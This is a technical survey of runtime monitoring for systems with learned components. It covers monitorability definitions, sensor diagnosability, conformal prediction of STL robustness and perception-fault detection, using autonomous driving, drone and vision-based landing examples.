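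A common definition calls a rule monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a final verdict. This guarantee is weak because the actual run may never follow that continuation. Researchers have proposed several stronger and weaker definitions. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) arranges them by what the monitor guarantees. Each row of the table adds a guarantee to the ones above it.

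| Level | Guarantee | A rule that reaches this level but no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | No verdict is ever wrong | "Recovery happens only a finite number of times" |
| Informative | At least one run leads to a verdict | "The second event is a success, or successes recur forever" |
| Persistently informative | After any finite trace, a verdict is still possible | "No failure ever happens, and success eventually comes" |
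| Partially complete | The monitor catches every violation, or confirms every run that satisfies the rule | "No object in the lane ever goes unreported" |
| Complete | The monitor does both | Only rules that hold in every run or in none |

Any rule reaches the first level, because a sound monitor is allowed never to give a verdict. The rule about failure and success shows why the third level is not enough for a detection requirement. A verdict always remains possible, because a failure at any time would settle it. But a run with neither a failure nor a success also breaks the rule, and no finite part of the run proves this violation. Detecting every violation requires a rule at the fourth level whose violations are provable, which means a safety property.

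The top level is nearly empty because Aceto and colleagues also count finite traces as complete runs. The empty trace either satisfies the rule or breaks it, so a complete monitor must give its verdict before the first event. Verdicts are final, so that verdict applies to every run.

Definitions of monitorability have caused confusion, and Aceto and colleagues report serious errors in some often-cited ones. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) has since presented a hierarchy of monitorability classes, with every proof checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, 2026) still finds competing definitions in the literature and proposes a logic for comparing them when observations are noisy.

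The vehicle's rule would be easy to monitor if the monitor could observe the lane directly. Any difficulty comes from the sensors, so the relevant test for the vehicle is diagnosability.

### Learned components and incomplete models

All these results assume that the set of possible runs is known, but for a learned component it usually isn't. Bollig distinguishes white-box systems, whose model is accurate, from gray-box systems, whose model leaves some behaviour open, and black-box systems, which have no reliable model. If the model of a black box allows every sequence of events, a hidden violation is never diagnosable, because every observation is compatible with a run that contains no violation.

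If an incomplete model allows runs that never happen in reality, it may contain critical pairs that don't matter. The monitor may then wait longer than necessary or raise no alarm, but any alarms it does raise are still correct, and any detection bound that holds in the model also holds in reality. If the model leaves out runs that do happen, both guarantees can fail, because an omitted harmless run can cause a false alarm and an omitted violation that looks normal can go undetected. It is therefore safer to start with a model that allows too many runs and to add restrictions only with evidence.

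The vehicle model can leave the neural network's failures unrestricted, letting the detector report or omit any object at any time, because the monitor sees those reports. But it must restrict the radar's errors. Suppose the radar registers every object within 0.1 s and never reports a phantom object in more than two consecutive comparisons. Three disagreements in a row then prove that the detector failed to report a real object. If the object stays in the lane, the alarm comes within the 0.45 s calculated earlier, which meets the bound. Diagnostic graphs for perception apply similar cross-checks to larger sets of sensors and modules.

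This argument depends mainly on the limit of two phantoms. If each comparison instead has an independent 1% chance of a phantom, any number of phantoms in a row is possible. Ten in a row have a probability of only 10⁻²⁰, but K does not depend on probability, so K O u never holds. This radar would fail exact diagnosability, although an alarm after several disagreements would almost always be right. Such a sensor therefore needs a probabilistic requirement.

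### When sensor readings may be corrupted

Probabilities are less useful against an attacker who chooses the errors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) derives conditions for this case, using a model of a mobile network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified fallback once the load leaves a "trigger set", a region inside the safe limits. Some measurements come from phones, which an attacker may control, and the attacker can change up to q measurement channels to any values.

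If there is no noise and the switch is immediate, the monitor can guarantee safety exactly when the system is **2q-sparse observable**, meaning that after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining ones still determine the system's state. To see why the number is 2q and not q, suppose that one of the thermometers in a room may be false, so q = 1. If there are two thermometers and they read 20°C and 90°C, either could be the false one. A third would agree with the correct one, and any one of the three still determines the temperature after the other two are removed. Without 2q-sparse observability, a safe state and an unsafe state can produce the same readings, which makes them a critical pair.

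The proof that the condition is necessary also assumes that the learned controller can drive the system into the hidden unsafe state. This assumption failed in 5 of the 14 configurations that Al-Eryani tested. All 5 had few actuators, and these systems may be safe without meeting the condition.

A monitor needs only the quantities that appear in the safety rule, so the condition for detection can be weaker than the condition for determining the full state. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, a monitor that had to determine the load in every cell could tolerate one corrupted channel. It could tolerate two for a rule about one cell and three for a rule about the total load. For rules about three of the cells, it could still tolerate only one.

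It also helps to know which channels an attacker can reach. The simulated network had six channels that relied on phones, plus counters inside the base stations that phones could not falsify. With two counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted phone channel. Three counters were enough to determine the state, so the monitor could tolerate corruption of all six phone channels. By the same reasoning, a monitor that reads only messages from agents under the attacker's control can tolerate no corruption.

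With noise, Al-Eryani uses a monitor that switches to the fallback if any state compatible with the readings lies beyond the trigger. This is the opposite of an alarm based on K, which waits until every compatible run contains a violation. As long as the noise stays within its assumed limit, the monitor never misses a state beyond the trigger, but it may interrupt the learned controller unnecessarily. It avoids interruptions while the true load is at most τ₀ exactly when

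γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

where τ is the trigger level, v is the limit on the noise over the observation window, and γ measures how strongly the readings respond to the safety-relevant quantities after the worst removal of 2q channels. With Al-Eryani's values of γ = 0.913, τ = 0.30 and τ₀ = 0.20, the noise limit can be at most about 0.046.

The calculated number of corrupted channels that a system can tolerate is unreliable when engineers fit the model to data. In Al-Eryani's tests, a model error of a fraction of one per cent changed this number by a factor of three but changed γ by only about one per cent. The exact test treats even a response so small that noise would hide it in practice as enough to determine the state. A claim that a monitor tolerates q corrupted channels therefore needs to include the smallest γ accepted.

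## How does a monitor check a rule, and can it warn before the rule is broken?

A monitor can check a temporal-logic rule by running a small state machine, called a **Moore machine**, alongside the system. At each step the machine reads the latest row of the trace, moves to its next state and outputs that state's verdict. It does not need to store the trace, because its current state contains everything about the past that still matters for the rule.

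Suppose a warehouse robot has the rule "after a stop command, motion must cease within three steps". Let s mean "a stop command arrives" and m mean "the robot is moving". The rule is then G(s → F≤3 ¬m), and its monitor needs five states:

| State | Next state if the robot is still | Next state if the robot is moving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 3 left if a stop command arrives, otherwise Clear | not yet decided |
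| 3 left | Clear | 2 left | not yet decided |
| 2 left | Clear | 1 left | not yet decided |
| 1 left | Clear | Violated | not yet decided |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | violated |

A second stop command during the countdown changes nothing, because the first has the earlier deadline and one halt by then satisfies both. The next table shows two runs that differ only at step 5.

| Step | Compliant run | State | Violating run | State |
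|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moving | Clear | moving | Clear |
| 2 | moving, stop command | 3 left | moving, stop command | 3 left |
| 3 | moving | 2 left | moving | 2 left |
| 4 | moving | 1 left | moving | 1 left |
| 5 | still | Clear | moving | Violated |
| 6 | still | Clear | still | Violated |

The verdict becomes final at step 5 in the violating run, and the halt at step 6 comes too late to change it. In the compliant run, the verdict never becomes final, because the robot might ignore a later command. If the rule covered only the command at step 2, the monitor could return "satisfied" at step 5.

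The formula requires only one step without motion, so the robot could drive off again at step 6. Keeping it still until someone releases it would require a different rule.

For more complicated formulas, a program can build the machine. Bollig constructs one machine that detects when the observations prove the rule satisfied and another that detects when they prove it broken. The monitor runs both in parallel, so it can have as many states as the product of their sizes. Longer deadlines also add states. The robot's rule needs d + 2 states for a deadline of d steps, although software can replace most of them with a counter.

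### How deadlines inside a rule postpone the verdict

The robot ignores the stop command from step 2 but doesn't break the rule until step 5. The monitor's detection delay is therefore zero, even though the robot's brakes may have failed three steps earlier.

When a rule contains several deadlines, they can add up. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard calculation of a **formula length**, the amount of further trace that is always enough to decide a formula. A condition on the current state has length 0. An "and" has the length of its longer part, and "always" or "eventually" adds the upper end of its time interval to the length of the condition it applies to.

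For example, a car might have the rule that whenever it strays 1.25 m from the centre of its lane, a five-second period within 1.25 m must begin in the next five seconds. The rule's length is ten seconds. If the car is outside the 1.25 m limit five seconds after straying, a violation is already certain, because every permitted period includes that moment. Otherwise the monitor may need the full ten seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 150 m.

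A monitor can reach a verdict earlier if it has a model of the system that rules out some continuations. Suppose the robot's brakes can reduce its speed by at most 0.5 m/s per step. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s when the command arrives, it will still be moving at 0.5 m/s or more three steps later, so a monitor with this model can return "violated" at step 2.

*Predictive Varanus* (2026) takes this approach with a model written in CSP, a notation for processes that interact through events. The monitor also checks whether the observed events are possible under the model, and it reports departures from the model separately from violations of the rule. Engineers need to know about these departures because an early verdict depends on the model being right.

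### Robustness values

**Signal temporal logic** (STL) can measure how close a system is to breaking a rule about quantities such as distance and speed, which the verdict "not yet decided" does not show. It gives each run a **robustness value** ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule, negative if the run breaks it, and zero on the boundary.

Each basic condition has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the system's state. For a minimum distance of 5 m, h is the distance minus 5. The robustness of the condition at time t is h(xₜ), and the temporal operators take the worst or best value over an interval:

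- Always: ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = min of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b
- Eventually: ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = max of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b

"And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose the vehicle measures distances of 9, 7, 6 and 8 m to the car ahead over four steps. For the rule "the distance is always at least 5 m", subtracting 5 from each distance gives 4, 2, 1 and 3, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 1 m. The vehicle could have been up to 1 m closer throughout without breaking the rule. For "the distance eventually reaches 10 m", subtracting 10 gives −1, −3, −4 and −2, and the robustness is the largest, −1 m. A rule that requires both has the lower of the two robustness values, −1 m.

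Each of these values is in the units of its condition. If a rule combines metres with degrees, engineers have to scale the values before their minimum is meaningful.

After two of the four steps, the "always" rule has a value of 2 m. Later steps can lower this value but never raise it, so a monitor has to predict those steps to warn before the rule is broken.

### Conformal prediction

A neural network can predict the rest of a run from its beginning, but the prediction may be wrong. **Conformal prediction** uses the network's errors on past runs to choose a safety margin. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, applied it to robustness values. To their knowledge, this gave the first formal guarantees for predictive monitors that use common neural networks without assumptions about the distribution of runs. Their direct method has four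 steps:

1. Train a network to predict future states.
2. Take K further runs for calibration. In each one, calculate the predicted robustness minus the true robustness. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. For an error level δ, let the margin C be the p-th smallest error, where p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new run, warn if the predicted robustness minus C is not positive.

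With 99 calibration runs and an error level of 10%, p is 90, so C is the 90th smallest error. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than C. This holds however poor the network is, but a poorer network has larger errors and so needs a larger margin.

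If C is 1.5 m and the network predicts a robustness of 2 m, the difference is 0.5 m and the monitor issues no warning. If it predicts 1.2 m, the difference is −0.3 m and the monitor issues a warning.

The margin is finite only if p is at most K, the number of calibration runs. This requires K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the error level. An error level of 10% requires at least 9 runs, and a level of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999.

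Lindemann and colleagues also propose an indirect method, which sets a margin for every predicted state and then calculates the worst robustness within those margins. It can show which part of a rule is at risk, but it divides δ by the number of predicted steps. In their aircraft test, with δ at 5% and 200 predicted steps, the indirect method needed at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

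The 2022 experiments used a simulated F-16 performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The rule required an altitude of at least 750 m for the next 200 steps (two seconds). The network learned from 1,520 runs and used only past altitudes. There were 5,680 calibration runs and 100 test runs.

The driving tests used two learned lane-keeping controllers on a long left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. One imitated recorded driving, and the other used a control barrier function, which is intended to keep the car within a safe set of states. Each controller had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The first rule limited the deviation from the lane centre to 2.25 m after the first ten seconds, and the second was the ten-second recovery rule described above.

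| Test, at an error level of 5% | Error within the margin | Violations without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 of 100 runs | 0 |
| Imitation controller, lane limit | 95 of 100 runs | 1 |
| Barrier controller, lane limit | 95 of 100 runs | 0 |
| Imitation controller, recovery | 98 of 100 runs | 1 |
| Barrier controller, recovery | 92 of 100 runs | 2 |

These results are for the direct method. The 92 is below the intended 95, but with 100 test runs, chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in eight. In every test the monitor predicted only once, at a fixed moment in the run, so the results do not cover a monitor that repeats the check throughout a trip.

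### When deployment differs from calibration

The ranking argument fails if deployed runs come from a different distribution. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate a larger margin, which remains valid if the distribution changes by at most a stated amount ε. One measure of change they use is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With this measure, p becomes ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉. For 99 calibration runs, an error level δ of 10% and a change ε of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th.

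If ε is as large as δ, no finite margin works, because the changed distribution could put a share δ of all runs into situations that never occurred in calibration, where the errors could be any size.

Even small physical changes can use up most of this allowance. In one test, five simulated drones flew among 14 obstacles, with a reference speed of 6 in calibration and 5.9 in deployment. Zhao and colleagues estimated the resulting change at 0.172, against an error level of 0.2. With 500 calibration runs, this raises the margin from the 401st smallest error to the 487th. On average over 50 repetitions, the larger margin covered the true robustness in more than the intended 80% of runs. In another test, where the drone also had to stay in contact with an observer on the ground, the ordinary margin covered the true robustness in less than 80% of runs.

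The estimate of ε came from runs of the changed system. Engineers do not have such runs before deployment, so until then ε is an assumption about how different the real world will be.

The calculation also takes time. For five drones, the direct method took about 0.05 s per run after the network had made its prediction. One version of the indirect method took 3.1 s, which is too long for a vehicle that must raise an alarm within 0.5 s.

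### Monitoring from camera images

The methods so far assume that the monitor can observe the system's state, such as an aircraft's altitude. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön et al., 2026) estimates robustness from images alone. Its rules concern the most recent steps, for example "the path ahead has been clear for the last 16 steps", so the monitor estimates whether a rule has held and does not forecast violations. It certifies a moment as safe if the estimated robustness minus the margin is positive, and otherwise marks it as uncertain.

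One design, the "rolling" monitor, estimates seven current quantities, stores them and combines the stored values over time. Another, the "semantic" monitor, directly estimates 70 minimum and maximum values over different time windows. Both can handle new rules without retraining. Robustness formulas without negation use only minimum and maximum, so if every input is too high by at most C, the result is also too high by at most C.

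The first test used a simulated robot at a pedestrian crossing, with 5,000 training runs, 1,000 calibration runs and 500 test runs at an error level of 10%. For a rule about the last 16 steps, the rolling monitor needed a margin of 2.25 and the semantic monitor needed 0.56. The rule held at almost every moment, but the rolling monitor certified only 60% of those moments as safe, while the semantic monitor certified 87%. The rolling monitor had the smaller margin over very short windows.

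Those figures come with a guarantee for one randomly chosen moment in each run. Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated the monitors so that the guarantee covers every moment of a run at once, which is closer to what a vehicle needs on a whole trip. With that calibration, both monitors certified only about 36% of moments for the same rule. Anytime-valid tests, which allow repeated checking, are another approach.

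### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the conformal monitor stays silent and the run then breaks the rule. The predicted robustness was greater than C and the true robustness is zero or less, so the prediction error must be greater than C. With an error level of 10%, that happens in at most 10% of runs:

Pr(violation and no warning) ≤ 0.1

This limits the probability, averaged over all runs, that a violation occurs and the monitor gives no warning. It does not limit the proportion of violations that the monitor misses. If violations occur in 1% of runs, a monitor that never warns meets the bound, because it misses a violation in only 1% of runs. A monitor that always warns also meets it.

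A joint bound, like the limit on integrity risk in aviation, is useful when it is much smaller than the rate of violations. To guarantee a warning for 90% of violations when 1% of runs contain one, δ must be 0.1%, which takes at least 999 calibration runs. If one run in 100,000 contains a violation, the same guarantee takes at least 999,999 calibration runs.

Hoxha and colleagues tested both monitors on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded road traffic. They turned the recordings into small overhead images and used 1,066 scenarios for calibration and 567 for testing. One safety rule was broken at about 4% of the time steps. For that rule, the semantic monitor wrongly certified 1.3% of all time steps as safe, which is well within the permitted 10% but amounts to 32% of the steps at which the rule was broken. The rolling monitor wrongly certified 10% of the unsafe steps,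 but it certified fewer of the safe ones.

Violations can also occur in more than 10% of the runs where the monitor stays silent. If a monitor is silent in only 20% of runs, the bound allows violations in half of them. Lindemann and colleagues state that their guarantee averages over all runs and over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 calibration runs, the actual coverage of any one margin typically varies by about three percentage points around 90%.

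An average can also hide poor predictions in rare situations. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car at an intersection where turning left or right is safe but driving straight on breaks a rule. If 95% of cars turn, a monitor that is right about every turn and wrong about every car that drives straight on is still right 95% of the time. The paper therefore calibrates the monitor separately for each kind of manoeuvre, so that the guarantee holds within each one. This requires calibration runs for every manoeuvre, including the rare ones.

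The same idea can guarantee a limit on the proportion of missed violations, which the ordinary method does not, if all the calibration runs are violations. Suppose engineers collect 99 runs that broke the rule and record the robustness the network predicted in each. If the monitor warns whenever a new prediction is no higher than the 90th smallest of these values, it will warn in at least 90% of future violating runs, on average. Finding 99 violating runs is difficult because it takes about 9,900 runs if 1% of them contain a violation. A simulator can produce violations faster, but they may differ from real ones, which brings back the problem of a changed distribution.

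None of these guarantees sets a minimum warning time. A prediction that a violation will occur within two seconds is correct even if the violation comes a hundredth of a second later, which may leave no time to act.

### Learned Markov models

A monitor can also estimate the probability of a violation from what it has observed in the current run. This requires a model of the system, such as a **hidden Markov model**, in which the system moves between states with certain probabilities and an observer receives only signals that depend on the state. From the signals so far, the monitor can calculate how likely each state is and how likely a violation is within the next h steps. It raises an alarm when this risk exceeds a threshold.

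*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn such models from simulated runs. Each transition probability is stored as a range, and the monitor uses the values within the ranges that give the highest risk. The ranges narrow as data accumulates, so the monitor is most cautious about the parts of the system with the least data. For example, suppose a range starts at 0.01 to 0.99, with a weight equal to ten samples. If the system visits a state ten times and takes a particular transition twice, the range narrows to 0.105 to 0.595. After 1,000 visits and 200 such transitions, it would be 0.198 to 0.208.

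If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor that uses the true model. The ranges converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows, but only if the engineers have identified the right set of states.

The tests included an aircraft landing while vehicles crossed the runway, and a robot observing another robot's position. Skurka and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, usually with 500 test traces. In one robot test, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, while the model with probability ranges almost never did. A regression model and a conformal monitor designed for systems without randomness were both less accurate.

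The monitor with ranges sometimes underestimated the risk in a simplified model of snakes and ladders, where the learner lacked some of the variables. The guarantee does not cover this situation, which is likely to arise with a learned component whose relevant states nobody has listed.

In another robot test, with 2,161 states, each risk estimate took about 20 milliseconds, well within the vehicle's half-second limit. But on a larger airport model, with 10,760 states, every method's risk estimates were far from the ideal monitor's, and the run on a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were much rarer in these models.

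## How can a monitor tell that a learned perception system is wrong?

A running system has no ground truth about which objects exist, so a monitor has to infer a learned detector's errors from indirect signs. According to Cheng and colleagues, a detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, assign the wrong class or give the wrong size. The main signs are an input unlike the training data, uncertainty in the network's output, disagreement between sensors or modules, and outputs that change in physically implausible ways.

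### Unfamiliar inputs

An **out-of-distribution** input differs from the network's training data. The simplest monitors measure general properties of an image, such as brightness, and reject the image if a value is rare in the training data. Other monitors use the network's internal activity. In one method that Cheng and colleagues describe, the monitor stores which neurons in a layer are active for each training image. It rejects a new image if its pattern differs from every stored pattern by more than a set number of neurons.

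Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs can reveal fog, a failing camera or an object of a kind missing from the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no category for dogs, so any answer it gives is wrong. The paper also stresses that an unfamiliar image does not always lead to a wrong answer. Networks handle many such images correctly, and rejecting those is a false alarm. Networks also fail on some ordinary images, which this kind of monitor accepts. These monitors can also miss gradual change, because each image may look normal even when thousands of them together show a shift.

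A monitor can also predict errors from the conditions in which the system is operating. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that learns readable rules linking weather, type of scene, time of day and image contrast to the detector's past errors. On driving data, it improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available. Because its predictions depend on these conditions, it cannot single out one missed pedestrian on a clear day.

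### The network's own uncertainty

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and a monitor can reject answers with a low one. But a network can give a wrong answer a high probability. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the classifier gave some digit a probability of at least 95%. Dividing the network's raw scores by three before converting them to probabilities made the probabilities less extreme. Rejecting answers below 60% then filtered out much of the clothing with little effect on the digits.

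Uncertainty is most useful for inputs that resemble the training data but are hard to read, such as a blurred or distant object. It is less useful for missed objects, because a detector that overlooks a crate outputs no box for it, and so no confidence value to check.

### Disagreement and implausible changes

A monitor can detect confident errors by comparing two sources, as the hypothetical vehicle's monitor does with camera and radar, but only when the sources fail differently. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) points out that two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong answer, so comparing them reveals no error. Comparison also fails in the earlier critical pair, where camera and radar both miss a crate.

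A monitor can detect some errors without a second sensor by comparing the perception system's outputs over time. An obstacle should not vanish while it is still in view, and its position should not jump further than it could have moved. Antonante and colleagues discuss a rule that if the detector labels an object a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must keep that label with a probability above 0.6 for the next five frames. A monitor can use such rules to detect flickering labels and sudden disappearances, but not an object that the detector has missed from the start, because the outputs are then consistently wrong.

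### Diagnostic graphs

A failed comparison shows that something is wrong, but not which source is at fault. Antonante and colleagues combine many comparisons in a **diagnostic graph**, which links each possible fault to the tests it can affect. Their basic algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results.

Suppose the vehicle also had a lidar (a laser scanner), and a test compared each pair of sensors. If only the camera misses a crate, the camera–radar and camera–lidar tests fail and the radar–lidar test passes. The explanation with the fewest faults is that the camera failed, which is correct. But if the radar and lidar both miss the crate and the camera detects it, the test results are the same, so the algorithm wrongly identifies the camera as faulty.

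A diagnostic graph is **κ-diagnosable** if the test results always identify the faults correctly when there are at most κ of them. The three-sensor example is 1-diagnosable. With only a camera and a radar, κ is zero, because a single failed test fits a fault in either. κ does not limit how long detection takes.

Antonante and colleagues applied the method to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. They monitored the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that fuses their results. Eighteen tests compared pairs of outputs for missing or extra obstacles, wrong positions and wrong classes. The number of faults that the monitor could certainly identify depended on how reliable the tests were:

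| Assumed behaviour of each test | κ |
|---|---|
| Fails exactly when at least one fault it covers is present | 5 |
| The same, but may pass or fail when all the faults it covers are present | 3 |
| Passes when there is no fault, but may pass or fail when there is one | 0 |

The behaviour in the last row is the easiest to achieve in practice. The monitor may identify the faults correctly, but there is no guarantee that it will.

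A probabilistic version of the method learns from data how often each test is wrong. It classified 93% of the fault states correctly but found only 67% of the actual faults (its recall). On the simpler task of detecting whether any fault exists, it was right in 77% of cases, while a basic rule that raises an alarm whenever any test fails was right in 89%. The probabilistic version did worse partly because it can dismiss a failed test as a false alarm.

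### Checking runway corners with a residual test

Vision-based landing gives a monitor an unusually good reference, because the size and position of a runway are known. A neural network finds the runway's corners in a camera image, and ordinary software calculates the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from them. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check the corners with a test from satellite navigation. A receiver with signals from more satellites than it needs can check whether all the measured distances fit one position. In the same way, the corners in an image should all fit one pose:

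1. The network outputs a pixel position for each corner, with a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. The software finds the pose that best fits these positions, giving less weight to uncertain coordinates.
3. It calculates where the real corners would appear from that pose. The differences from the network's positions are the **residuals**.
4. It scales the residuals by the standard deviations, squares them and adds them up.
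5. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the image.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain for the check. If the network's errors follow its stated uncertainties, the sum has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds x is e^(−x/2). A false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires a threshold of about 23.

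In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close to the aircraft. No pose fits such a runway, so the residuals are large. Valentin and colleagues injected this error into their validation images, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that residuals can reveal this one type of error in single images.

The test cannot detect errors that fit another pose. If all the corners shift together, the software may find a wrong pose that matches them perfectly. The monitor also raises too many false alarms if the network's uncertainty estimates are too small, and it can miss real faults if they are too large.

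### What a protection level adds

An image can pass the residual test and still give a wrong position. A **protection level** is a limit on how large the error can be, and it holds with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate one for each direction of movement and each angle. In simplified notation:

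PL = gλ + kσ

Here g is the pose error that the worst possible fault causes per unit of residual, and λ is the size of fault, measured in the residuals, that the test misses with exactly the permitted probability. The second term covers ordinary noise. In it, σ is the standard deviation of the pose estimate and k depends on the permitted risk. As in satellite navigation, the aircraft can use the position only while the protection level is below the alert limit. Otherwise it must rely on other instruments.

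Bruvik and colleagues simulated a camera 1 km from a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with a typical error of one pixel. When they used only the runway's four corners, the protection level along the direction of flight was more than 400 m. With 30 points along the runway edges, it fell below 26 m. The horizontal alert limit for a Category I precision approach is 40 m, so four corners would be too few and 30 points might be enough. But they allowed an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times the ICAO limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach.

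The calculation also assumes that each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault, independently of the others. Satellite navigation has historical records to support its fault rates, but nobody has comparable data for a network's runway points.

Independence between corner faults matters most with four corners. Determining the six unknowns takes at least three good corners, each providing two coordinates, so the four-corner protection level covers only single-corner faults. If faults are independent, the chance that two corners are wrong at once is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, small enough to ignore beside a risk of 10⁻⁵. But a network that misplaces the far end of the runway gets two corners wrong at once. Although the residual test detected the 184 m error, a four-corner protection level would not cover an error of that kind.

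### A comparison of landing monitors

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors for a network that finds the runway in an image:

- The flight-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and orientation against the approach for which engineers designed the system.
- The unfamiliar-input monitor checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against the training data.
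- The internal monitor compares values from a late layer of the network with those recorded for correct detections during training.

Each monitor was scored on three measures, all of them shares of the full set of images. **Safety gain** is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. **Residual hazard** is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. **Availability cost** is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. Safety gain and residual hazard therefore add up to the network's error rate.

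The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. The strict matching standard required the area shared by the predicted and true boxes to be at least 70% of their combined area. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
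|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Flight conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the network's errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. The network's error rate on the accepted images was almost as high as its rate on all images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have left a residual hazard of about 0.120, not much worse than the monitors' 0.105.

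In a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the images with blur, fog, brightness changes and noise. Under the mildest random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images. The unfamiliar-input monitor reduced the residual hazard to 0.000, but its availability cost was 0.679. It rejected 99.8% of the images, including nearly all of those the network got right, so it scored almost the same as a monitor that rejected everything would have.

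Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. They still conclude that systems with these monitors have too little availability for safety-critical use.

Under the strongest noise, by contrast, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the internal monitor accepted most of them, leaving a residual hazard of 0.769. This is a serious weakness in a monitor that depends on the network it checks, because the same noise can disrupt both.

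### Why accuracy per image does not establish a detection bound

Dario et al. and Valentin et al. scored images one at a time. Separate images don't show when an error began, so neither group could measure detection delay. Bruvik et al. likewise calculated error bounds for individual camera positions. Valentin et al. reported that their networks process 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop, but processing speed is only one part of the delay.

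Antonante and colleagues tested continuous driving. In one simulated run, a deer crossed the road and the camera failed to detect it. The first alarm came 7.19 s before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 s to stop. The 7.19 s is a **lead time**, measured from the alarm to the harm, not a detection delay. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a lead time is meaningful only if both the alarm and the failure event are identified. The alarm stopped for a while when the deer left the radar's field of view, because neither the camera nor the lidar had detected it.

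Some studies of learned robot controllers measure when alarms occur relative to the start of a failure, although they monitor the whole task and not perception alone. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *ReAP* (2026) both used an AI model to mark approximately when each failure began. In one setting of the *Hide-and-Seek* tests, a comparison monitor raised its alarms after that point by an average of 27% of the run's length, while the paper's own monitor raised them slightly before it. *ReAP* also reports early alarms on average. For one of its two controllers, the monitors that warned even earlier raised substantially more false alarms.

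These averages cover only the failures that a monitor detected, and they express delay as a fraction of the run, so they give no maximum delay in seconds. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) instead measures the time from the start of the run to the first alarm, which depends partly on when the failure begins.

A good detection score for whole runs can mislead. In *RESCUE* (2026), all 262 failed test runs timed out after 220 steps, so a run's length was a strong clue that it had failed. One type of monitor, set to raise false alarms in 5% of validation runs, raised them in 26.5% of test runs.

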